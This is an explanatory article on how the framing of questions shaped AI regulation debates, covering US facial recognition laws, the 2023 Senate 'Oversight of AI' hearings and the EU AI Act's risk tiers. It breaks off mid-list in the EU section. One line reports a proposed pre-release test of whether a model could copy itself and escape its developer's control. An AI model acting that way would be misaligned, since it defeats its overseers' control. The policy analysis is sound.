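# How the choice of question frames shaped AI regulatory debates

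## What is a question frame, and how can it shape a law?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies and public agencies build and use AI systems. Few legislatures had considered it before about 2017. Since then the United States Congress, California, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all debated AI laws, and each debate has tended to focus on one question at a time. European officials asked how risky each use of AI is. California legislators asked how large a model must be before its developer owes the public special care. Other arguments have been about whether developers should let anyone download their models, or whether a rule would slow innovation.

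A question frame is the question that organises a policy debate and so determines which problems and remedies are relevant. Legislators who ask how large a model is, for example, have little reason to discuss a small program that screens job applicants, even if it treats people badly. It is harder to tell how much a frame shapes the final law, because lobbying, institutions and events can often explain the same result. The tools for studying frames come from political science, and most are decades older than any AI bill.

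### Who decides what the argument is about

Any modern society has far more potential conflicts than its politics can handle. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, put the number in the billions and argued that institutions filter them. A conflict can go unaddressed because no public body has the power to act on it, or because no vote forces a decision on it. Schattschneider wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that the way a legislature, party or agency works favors some disputes and excludes others.

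From there Schattschneider reached the claim that underlies the idea of a question frame: "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". College debating teams agree on the motion before they start, but political opponents rarely agree on what they are arguing about, because whoever settles that gains an advantage. A bigger rival topic is therefore a greater threat to a cause than its declared opponents are, because it takes the public's attention and the cause fades without anyone having argued against it. Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and granted that a point of view cannot be proved, so the evidence has to come from cases.

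*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a practice of confining official decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, procedures and institutions. A non-decision is an issue that such pressures keep from ever reaching a decision. A vetoed bill or a defeated amendment is different, because there is a record of who decided and when. The paper's example comes from a study of "Springdale", a small American town whose school administrators had grievances. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet and nobody had to decide on their grievances.

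Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision cannot be observed, but argued that the grievance can be, as can the rules and habits that hold it back. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) still found the concept confused, because it covers both deliberate, covert suppression and a general bias in the system that no one planned. This objection matters for AI law because a clause's absence from a bill does not by itself show a non-decision. There must also be evidence that someone raised the matter, in testimony, a draft or a petition, and that it was dropped before anyone voted.

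Even then, the motive can be unclear. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. For example, a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see them all pass without having shown any power over Congress. Similarly, when a sponsor removes a clause before filing a bill, an opponent may have forced it out, or the sponsor may have guessed that one would.

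### How an issue gets its turn

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, come up for official decision. One of the most widely used accounts is John Kingdon's, from a 1984 book about the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain it, Kingdon rejected the tidy picture in which officials spot a problem, commission some options and choose the best one. He described three streams that run separately:

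- In the problem stream, officials' attention lurches from one trouble to another.
- In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies and interest groups work on proposals for years, often with some other problem in mind. A proposal lasts if it looks workable and affordable and if colleagues, voters and elected officials could stomach it.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood make officials willing or unwilling to act.

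A major law becomes possible when the streams meet during a short "window of opportunity". Most windows close unused. Kingdon called the people who join the streams "policy entrepreneurs". They invest time and money in a favoured solution and wait for a problem to attach it to.

A focusing event is a sudden event, such as a disaster or a scandal, that draws official attention to a problem. Kingdon doubted that such events achieve much alone. On a crowded agenda, attention to them fades unless they confirm a worry people already had, and it may last only where officials know a remedy exists. This matters for question frames because people who already have a remedy have good reason to promote the question it answers.

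Scholars have applied Kingdon's scheme widely but not always carefully. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied it from 2014 to 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on their definitions. Because the terms are so loose, a determined author can find three streams behind almost any law in hindsight.

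Cairney and Zahariadis distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of information. Ambiguity means that people can understand the same problem in several ways, and more information does not necessarily remove it. People have described tobacco as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal product that adults may choose, a danger to the public, and an epidemic. Each description is based on facts and points towards a different law.

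In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) followed eight issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and child abuse. They coded press coverage, congressional records and directories of interest groups, and concluded that every policy has competing images but the public tends to attend to one at a time. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Some of that change surely came from learning, since the country had by then spent billions of dollars on the technology, so skillful framing doesn't explain every new image.

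Baumgartner and Jones paired an issue's image with its venue, meaning the committee, agency, court or level of government that handles it. Different venues can accept different images of the same issue at the same time, so a group that loses in one venue can describe its cause differently and try another. Change of this kind tends to come in bursts. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* presents the theory as punctuated equilibrium, in which the same institutions produce long runs of small adjustments and occasionally a radical departure.

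### What a frame contains

The best-known definition of framing comes from the study of news. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable or memorable in a way that promotes a particular view. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news reports often presented foreign civil wars as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression as atheistic, and recommended that the United States support the other side.

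Entman held that a frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and none of them pressed for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, few people took up the idea, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. This is an unusually clear example of a non-decision that the press helped produce.

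A law has a frame too, even when nobody has written one down. Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, reads it off by working backwards from the remedy. If a government offers women training so that they can win promotion, it implies that women's lack of training is what holds them back, and the habits of the people who hand out promotions drop out of the discussion. Bacchi puts six questions to a policy:

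1. What problem does it imply?
2. What assumptions lie underneath?
3. How did this view of the problem come about?
4. What does it leave unproblematic?
5. What effects does it have?
6. How have people spread and defended it, and how could others challenge it?

Bacchi's method then requires analysts to ask the same questions of their own proposals. It looks for assumptions that policymakers may never have noticed, rather than for manipulation. This makes it good at finding what a bill takes for granted, but it does not show who introduced those assumptions. Finding that out requires drafts, transcripts and lobbying records.

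The word "framing" covers two practices, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. One of them, equivalence framing, describes the same facts in different words. Entman recounts the standard experiment, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people and the other as having a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the first. When the same programmes were described by their deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a one-third chance that nobody would, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

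Emphasis framing draws attention to some considerations over others. In an American survey that Entman cites, a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Respondents need not have been confused, because liberty and health both matter, and a sensible person may lean toward whichever one they have been reminded of. A committed civil libertarian might have rejected testing under either wording. Almost all disputes over AI law involve emphasis framing. A shift in opinion after the question changes does not prove that anyone has tricked the public.

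A single speaker rarely sets a frame. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) distinguishes the frames that individual lobbyists promote from the definition of an issue that a whole policy community comes to share. *Framing by the Flock* (Junk and Rasmussen, 2019) tested this difference on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Advocates did better when a camp of like-minded groups emphasized the same frame, but an individual advocate's choice of frame did not have that effect. The question that frames a debate is therefore more likely to come from a coalition than from one advocate.

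### How researchers count frames, and what they miss

In hand coding, people read the texts and mark each one according to written rules. They can handle irony and context, but they are slow. Entman complained that coders often just add up positive and negative statements, giving an opening sentence the same weight as a stray remark near the end.

Keyword dictionaries are a faster way to identify frames. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) applied them to about 4.9 million public Twitter posts tagged #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. A text counted towards the ethics, innovation or competition frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, and it could count towards all three. By this rule, about 90 per cent of the newspaper articles used the innovation frame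 and 68 per cent the ethics frame, compared with 19 and 5 per cent of the public's posts. Part of that gap probably reflects length, since an article has hundreds of words that could match a list and a post has a few dozen. A keyword also shows only that a writer mentioned ethics, and the article may have been about something else.

Topic models find words that tend to occur together, without a predefined list, and the researcher names each cluster. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, notes that such models struggle to tell an interpretation from a cluster of words. Two senators who disagree completely about police cameras will use much the same vocabulary. Kubli instead has a language model summarise the texts and suggest candidate frames, which experts then merge or discard. For European Parliament debates on AI, the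 candidates included benefits, risks and effects on work. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used topic models to find topics in news articles and social media posts, then took those topics to 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The interviews revealed uses of frames that word counts could not, such as working out who bears responsibility for a system's effects. Because AI professionals do not vote on bills, the study is better evidence about the discussion around legislators than about legislators themselves.

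Time-series analysis also considers timing. If one group's use of a frame regularly predicts another's, the first group may be leading. Schiff ran such models on weekly counts and found that public attention to AI predicted congressional attention, except on ethics. Schiff warns against reading this as cause and effect, because an outside event could have influenced both groups.

All of these methods count what people wrote, so they miss questions that nobody asked. To notice a missing question, a researcher needs an independent source of what might have come up, such as an earlier draft, a similar law in another place, or the testimony of a group that wanted something else.

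### Facial recognition, 2018 to 2020

Facial recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in others, and police use it to identify suspects. In the United States, two questions about it competed within about two years and led to different kinds of results.

One question was whether face recognition software worked equally well on everybody. In February 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three companies' programs for a related task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. On 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from Africa and Europe, the programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. All three companies issued new versions, and a follow-up study by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7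 to 30.4 percentage points. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or two African American people than two white people. The agency was well suited to measuring error rates, but it had no authority to decide whether police should have the software.

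Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, objected to the question of how to fix bias in AI in a December 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that bias was real, but argued that people who set out to fix a biased system have already assumed that the system should exist. Facial recognition was one of their examples. To make the software better at recognising Black women, a company needs more pictures of Black women, and the improved software lets the police track those women more reliably. In January 2019, for example, IBM released a collection of a million annotated face images to help researchers make the technology fairer. NBC News reported that March that the pictures came from the photo site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

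San Francisco took up the other question, whether public authorities should use the technology at all. In May 2019 its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for an ordinance that forbids city departments to obtain or use facial recognition or information derived from it. According to the ordinance's findings, the threat to civil rights and civil liberties substantially outweighs the claimed benefits. The ordinance did not cover private businesses. Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts passed bans the same year.

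Washington State took a third approach in March 2020, with a law that lets state and local agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions. An agency must file a notice and publish an accountability report, and a person must review any decision with serious consequences. Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies and a few other cases. Vendors must allow independent tests of their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, and must produce a plan to reduce any such differences found. In Bacchi's terms, the San Francisco ordinance treats the use of the technology as the problem, while the Washington law treats careless or untested use as the problem.

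The two questions overlapped. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots, and the ACLU used this finding about accuracy to argue for a moratorium. San Francisco's findings also mention both racial injustice and surveillance. The two places differed in other ways as well. San Francisco's police said they were not using the technology, so a ban changed little for them. The ACLU had been promoting local surveillance ordinances since 2016, which gave the supervisors a model to work from. In Washington, Microsoft had published its own proposals for a facial recognition law in December 2018, including independent testing, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. Each place had a ready solution that suited its question, much as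 Kingdon would have expected, so the example cannot show how much the question alone shaped the law.

### Four things to check

These ideas reduce to four checks that anyone can run on the record of an AI law.

1. What question did people argue over? Bill texts, hearing titles and veto messages usually show it, and Bacchi's trick of reading backwards from the remedy helps where they do not. In Washington the question was under what conditions agencies may use facial recognition.

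2. Who put it? The answer should name people and organisations, with dates, and should allow for a coalition. In Washington the record points to Nguyen and Microsoft.

3. What got no hearing, no clause or no vote? The stage matters. A matter that never got a hearing comes closest to a pure non-decision. One that witnesses raised and drafters left out is a weaker case, and one that legislators voted down is no case at all, since it was simply a defeat. The ACLU's Washington branch asked for a moratorium, and the law contains none. Governor Jay Inslee also vetoed a section that would have created a task force on the technology, for want of money in the budget. The veto was a decision, but it removed a place where the larger question could have come up again.

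4. Did the omitted matter return, and where? A quick return in another venue suggests that the frame delayed or moved the issue. If the matter never returns, the frame may have held, or few people may have cared, and only evidence that somebody went on asking can tell those apart. In this case the return was quick. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The focusing event concerned policing and had nothing to do with software, yet it revived a worry that was already there. In June 2021 the council of King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, a month before the state law took effect.

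## Who set the questions in Congress, and which went unasked?

Members of Congress discussed AI years before they came close to regulating it, and from 2017 to 2019 they did much of this on Twitter. Schiff's keyword counts for those years cover three overlapping frames: innovation (growth, productivity and new business), ethics (bias, rights, transparency and safety) and competition (mainly the danger of losing to China).

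| Who wrote | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public, on Twitter | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 242,804 (5%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Members of Congress, on Twitter | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 413 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,921 (68%) | 3,957 (69%) |

Congress members' posts on AI changed in ways the totals don't show. In early 2017 almost none mentioned ethics. By the end of 2019 about half did, more than mentioned innovation, and the share mentioning competition had grown from zero to about a quarter. Among the public, the share mentioning ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8, so Congress is very unlikely to have picked up ethics from a wave of public posts.

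Schiff then tested whether a busy week for the public went with a busy week for Congress. A plain comparison of the two counts would mislead, because interest in AI was growing everywhere and any two growing series look related. Schiff therefore used a standard technique for data that drift over time, the ARIMA model (short for autoregressive integrated moving average). For the public and Congress it amounts to two equations:

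C(t) = b × P(t) + n(t)

n(t) − n(t−1) = e(t) + θ × e(t−1)

Here C(t) is the number of congressional posts on AI in week t, P(t) is the number of public posts, and n(t) is everything else that affected Congress's posting that week. n(t) can drift, because each week adds an unpredictable change, e(t), and a fraction θ of the previous week's change carries over. After accounting for this drift, b measures how much more Congress posted in weeks when the public posted more.

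A one-standard-deviation rise in weekly public posts was associated with about 1.5 more congressional posts, a 22 per cent increase on the weekly average of 6.7. The increase was 20 per cent for posts about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and close to zero for competition. The ethics result could be due to chance. A busy week in Congress was associated with only 2 per cent more public posts. Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, which models the public, Congress and the newspaper together and predicts each week from the previous two. It showed the same pattern, and public posts accounted for 9 or 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention.

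The ethics result is weaker than it sounds because members of Congress averaged only about two posts a week that mentioned ethics, which left little for a model to detect, and 13 per cent is not far below 20. Schiff's caution about cause and effect applies to all of these links. The "public" here is only the people who used #AI, and Schiff suspects they differ from the academics and campaigners who worry about ethics. Those specialists may have reached Congress more directly. The ACLU's test of Amazon's software on photos of members of Congress may also have helped, but the models did not include individual events.

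### Ethics in the introduction, innovation in the plan

Official strategies are a better guide than posts to what the government meant to do, because a post commits nobody to anything. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government listed on its AI website as key strategy texts. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and frames in it. Innovation came up in 59 of the documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the most used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

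Ethics tended to appear more in documents' introductions and mission statements than in their recommendations. It was also often treated as a means to another goal, such as wider adoption of AI. In 2020, the Commerce Department worried that suspicions of bias might "slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

The most common problem mentioned was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the difficulty of making AI act on human values together made up about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned. Just over half of the proposed solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or a larger technical workforce. Documents repeatedly called for training workers, but hardly any suggested a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. If we infer the problem from the proposed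 solution, as Bacchi suggests, the call for training frames the problem as workers' lack of skills and leaves out the question of who gains from automation.

Scandals had little effect on these texts. Forty of them cited an event such as a technical breakthrough or a rival's military advance, and ten cited a scandal, disaster or protest. Schiff suggests that officials took up ethical problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and passed over those, such as inequality, that would have tested the limits of what American policymakers accept. Agencies also kept to their usual work. A road safety agency, for example, can write about the safety of driverless cars, but inequality is outside its responsibilities.

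Schiff was the only coder. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so they are thin evidence about Congress. A website meant to present the nation's AI strategy would also tend to list texts that favour AI. Some military and intelligence documents were unusually firm on ethics. The Air Force, for example, warned in its strategy that AI is not the solution to every problem. The documents do not fit Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a non-decision very well, because officials included ethics as a concern, though they seldom attached a proposal to it.

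### License the model or regulate the use?

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress was dealing with a product that voters had tried themselves. On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the first of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, remarked that the subcommittee could not have held such a hearing a year earlier. The witnesses that day were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the session almost word for word.

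The senators' own question was how to avoid repeating their mistake with social media. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," said the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and senators of both parties repeated the comparison all morning. The comparison supported acting early and giving people the right to sue. Altman resisted it, saying that "it's tempting to use the frame of social media", but that ChatGPT was a tool people used to write things and needed a different response.

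The two companies had brought answers to another question: what should a law apply to? OpenAI's answer was the model. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specific rules in plain English, Altman gave him three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
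3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit the results.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the line for a licence would fall. Altman said the easiest method was a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He would have preferred to define the line by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would not need a licence, although lighter rules might still cover them.

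Montgomery, speaking for IBM, asked for "precision regulation", with rules for particular applications of AI and none for the technology itself. Riskier uses would face stricter rules, and the law would define which uses were high-risk. People would have to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems, which would include testing for bias. Montgomery told Senator Chris Coons that the EU's draft AI Act took much the same approach.

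Altman proposed model-level regulation, or rules that depend on properties of the model itself, while Montgomery proposed use-level regulation, or rules that depend on what an AI system is used for. Each proposal left a gap that the other would have filled. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. A program that screened job applicants badly in 2023 would therefore have needed no licence. Under IBM's plan such a program would probably have counted as high-risk, but the developer of a powerful general model would have had few obligations until somebody put it to a risky use.

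Hirono doubted that either licensing or a list of uses would work. She could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology. She also pointed out that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, so a list of uses would not separate the two, but hardly anyone pursued this point.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, reduced the matter to two yes-or-no questions. He said that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too and whether there should be an agency to issue it. Altman agreed to both. IBM's Montgomery said no to the agency, then conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. In a memo published by the end of the day, the law firm Akin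 Gump (2023) reported that the witnesses had advocated licensing and transparency, but omitted IBM's objection from its summary.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before OpenAI raised the idea, and he said he would reintroduce it. Pillsbury, another law firm, counted Welch, Graham, Booker and the Judiciary Committee's chair, Dick Durbin, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Montgomery said that IBM had been calling for precision regulation for years. OpenAI and IBM both fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

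Hawley thought an agency would end up controlled by the companies it regulated. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus answered that lawsuits could take a decade and that the law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal liked the idea of liability and also warned that ten new agencies would achieve nothing without money and scientists.

### Who testified, and what they took for granted

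Licensing and precision regulation differ a great deal, but a critic could say that both start from the industry's picture of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, makes that case from all six hearings, which ran to 15 hours of testimony in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that industry witnesses brought three assumptions and that senators adopted them:

- *AI will bring enormous benefits.* The largest figure came from a professor, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.
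- *AI is inevitable.* William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Booker used the same image.
- *American AI carries American values.* Coons, for example, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies.

Leach argues that these assumptions together narrow the choice of remedies before anyone has proposed one. Under them, future benefits outweigh present harms, a law to slow development looks futile, and a strict law looks foreign.

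Leach, a critic of the industry, predicts that AI will never live up to its makers' promises, but the speed of progress since Leach wrote counts against that. The method also favours Leach's conclusion, because Leach looked for assumptions that serve the industry and quotes examples of them without counting how often senators said the opposite. Some quotations stop early. Leach quotes Durbin on AI's enormous potential, ending with "The list goes on and on". In Hendrix's transcript, Durbin's next words are "And then of course, the danger." Leach also quotes Booker's excitement about the future but omits his next sentence, in which he said that the destructiveness of recent technologies was what really concerned him.

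The evidence better supports the argument about inevitability. Hawley asked all three witnesses whether to pause development for six months, as an open letter had proposed that spring. None of them backed a pause in training, although Marcus, who had signed the letter, wanted companies to hold back mass releases until they could show the products were safe. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal said that the rest of the world would not wait. The discussion lasted perhaps ten minutes, and the senators who ended it argued that a pause was impractical, not that it would be harmful in itself.

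Leach says that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and gives their number as 21 in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Leach's appendix lists 21 names. Eight are labelled only "tech industry". Three more, including Marcus, have both an industry label and an academic or research one, and two had formerly worked in the industry. Industry witnesses therefore made up 8 of the 21 on a strict count and 13 on a loose one, which includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to criticise the company. The other eight were three professors, three media executives, a state election official and a policy adviser who also taught at Berkeley.

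"Overwhelmingly" is too strong, then, but the list's more telling gap is that it includes no trade union or civil rights organisation. Blumenthal called the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare", and in May 2023 he asked two company executives and a professor about it, none of whom represented the people who might lose their jobs. Altman expected better jobs to follow and thought the government would have to do most of the work of easing the change. Montgomery said that IBM had promised to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus thought that AI might affect jobs differently from earlier technologies, though perhaps not for decades, and then changed the subject by pointing out that Altman had not named his own worst fear.

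### What senators raised, and what they did not

Leach concludes that the hearings obscured or ignored many existing harms. The May transcript supports this only in part, because senators raised several of these harms without prompting from the witnesses' proposals.

Privacy came up repeatedly. Hawley asked about systems that use personal data to learn how to hold a person's attention. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Congress had never passed a national privacy law, and Ossoff asked Altman whether the country needed one. Altman said it would be good, and that people should at least be able to opt out of having companies train on their data. Ossoff then asked how that could work for data collected from the open web. Altman replied that he had meant only what users type into the system. This left out most of the data that such models learn from, and Ossoff moved on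 to other subjects.

On copyright, Blackburn asked Altman to promise not to train on songwriters' and artists' work without their consent. He said creators should benefit and have control, but did not make the promise. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about payment for local newspapers. The subject then moved to other hearings. Coons, who chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property, announced that it would hold hearings in June and July, and the fourth "Oversight of AI" hearing was about journalism.

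Booker pressed the witnesses twice on market power. Altman said that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in regulators having fewer companies to watch. Marcus feared a mixture of technocracy and oligarchy. Blumenthal still listed monopoly among the subjects the hearing had not covered, which suggests that Booker's first round of questions had made little impression. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, includes competition, jobs and intellectual property among the topics of the third hearing, in September 2023.

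Jobs and market power came up in hearings, so they did not strictly count as non-decisions. But Graham could ask every witness for a yes or no on licensing because it was a specific proposal. Nobody had brought one for jobs or market power, and questions about them tended to end in general agreement that the matter was important.

Other matters did not get even that far in May 2023:

- No senator asked how much energy or water AI uses. Marcus mentioned the energy cost and "huge climate impact" of training, but as a reason for countries to agree on common rules, so that companies would not have to train a separate model for each.
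- No one asked about the working conditions of the people who label data and check outputs for AI companies. Leach raises both this and the environmental costs.
- Older kinds of automated decision got only passing remarks. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, warned against losing sight of AI that was not generative, and Montgomery noted that a company which discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible whether or not it used an AI tool. No senator asked whether people could find out that such a tool had rejected them.

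Facial recognition, the subject of several city bans four years earlier, came up mainly as a model of good practice. Blumenthal praised the federal measurement agency's accuracy tests for face recognition software and asked whether chatbots should have similar scorecards. No one asked whether the police should have the software at all.

### What became of licensing

Senators of both parties kept pursuing the idea for a few months. The White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading companies just before the second hearing, in July 2023, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) described "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating AI. On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and companies whose models served high-risk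 purposes such as facial recognition. The framework combined OpenAI's question with IBM's and added the right to sue that Hawley wanted. It addressed Blumenthal's fear about jobs only by requiring the new body to monitor and report on employment. None of its five headings covered copyright or market power.

No committee voted on licensing before that Congress ended in January 2025, even though the proposal had a prominent question, a willing company, supporters in both parties and three hearings. Controlling the question was clearly not enough to bring the proposal to a vote. The subcommittee could hold hearings but could not create a regulator by itself. Meanwhile, Senate leaders ran their own closed forums on AI, and their May 2024 roadmap put federal research spending first and did not propose a licence.

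Hawley's question about lawsuits came to a more definite end than licensing, which nobody had to vote against. In June 2023 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted Altman's suggestion of a compute threshold, but only to require that developers report on their largest models and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. Graham had asked in 2023 whether dangerous tools should need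 a licence, while Cruz asked about a burden on the race with China. The wording alone does not explain the different answer, because the political climate and OpenAI's commercial position had also changed, and Altman's original plan had covered only the most capable models.

In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not release its model, a condition close to the licence the two senators had proposed two years earlier. That autumn Hawley also introduced a bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to make large companies report the jobs they cut because of AI.

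## What did the EU leave out by asking how risky each use is?

When IBM asked the Senate in May 2023 for rules on particular uses of AI, the European Union had been working on such a law for two years. The Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones. Most of its drafts are public, so readers can trace which problems lawmakers covered by asking how risky each use is, which they left out, and when they later added some of those.

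Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the state in the chair, known as the presidency, writes the compromise drafts.

### A product-safety law for software

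In 2018 the Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI. Members soon said industry pressure had led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 white paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, but the published version did not. Keeping either the terms or the moratorium would have raised the question San Francisco answered in 2019, whether a use should be allowed at all. In the published white paper, the Commission instead asked which uses were high-risk.

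According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), 1,215 people and organisations answered a public consultation on the white paper, including 352 businesses and business associations and 22 trade unions. Most respondents preferred a risk-based approach to blanket rules. The Commission then compared four main options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, a risk-based law across all sectors, and one set of requirements for every AI system. None mainly gave people rights or made companies pay for harm, because the Commission was handling liability separately. This is what Schattschneider meant by the definition of alternatives. The risk-based law was bound to look moderate compared with one that set the same requirements for a spam filter and a surgical robot.

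The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Euronews (2021) described the scheme as a pyramid with four levels:

| Risk level | Examples in the 2021 proposal | What the proposal required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | A ban |
| High | Screening job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams; safety parts of lifts or medical devices | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
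| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | Telling people that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | Nothing new |

An AI system was high-risk if it was a safety part of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law. It was also high-risk if it served a purpose on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. The Commission could add new purposes to the list on its own, but only within those eight areas.

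The duties came from EU product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and electrical goods. For a program that ranks job applicants, the process would run like this:

1. The company that develops the program, called the provider, states its intended purpose.
2. Since ranking applicants is on the list, the provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security.
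3. The provider assesses whether the program meets these requirements. For most purposes on the list, it could do this without an outside inspector.
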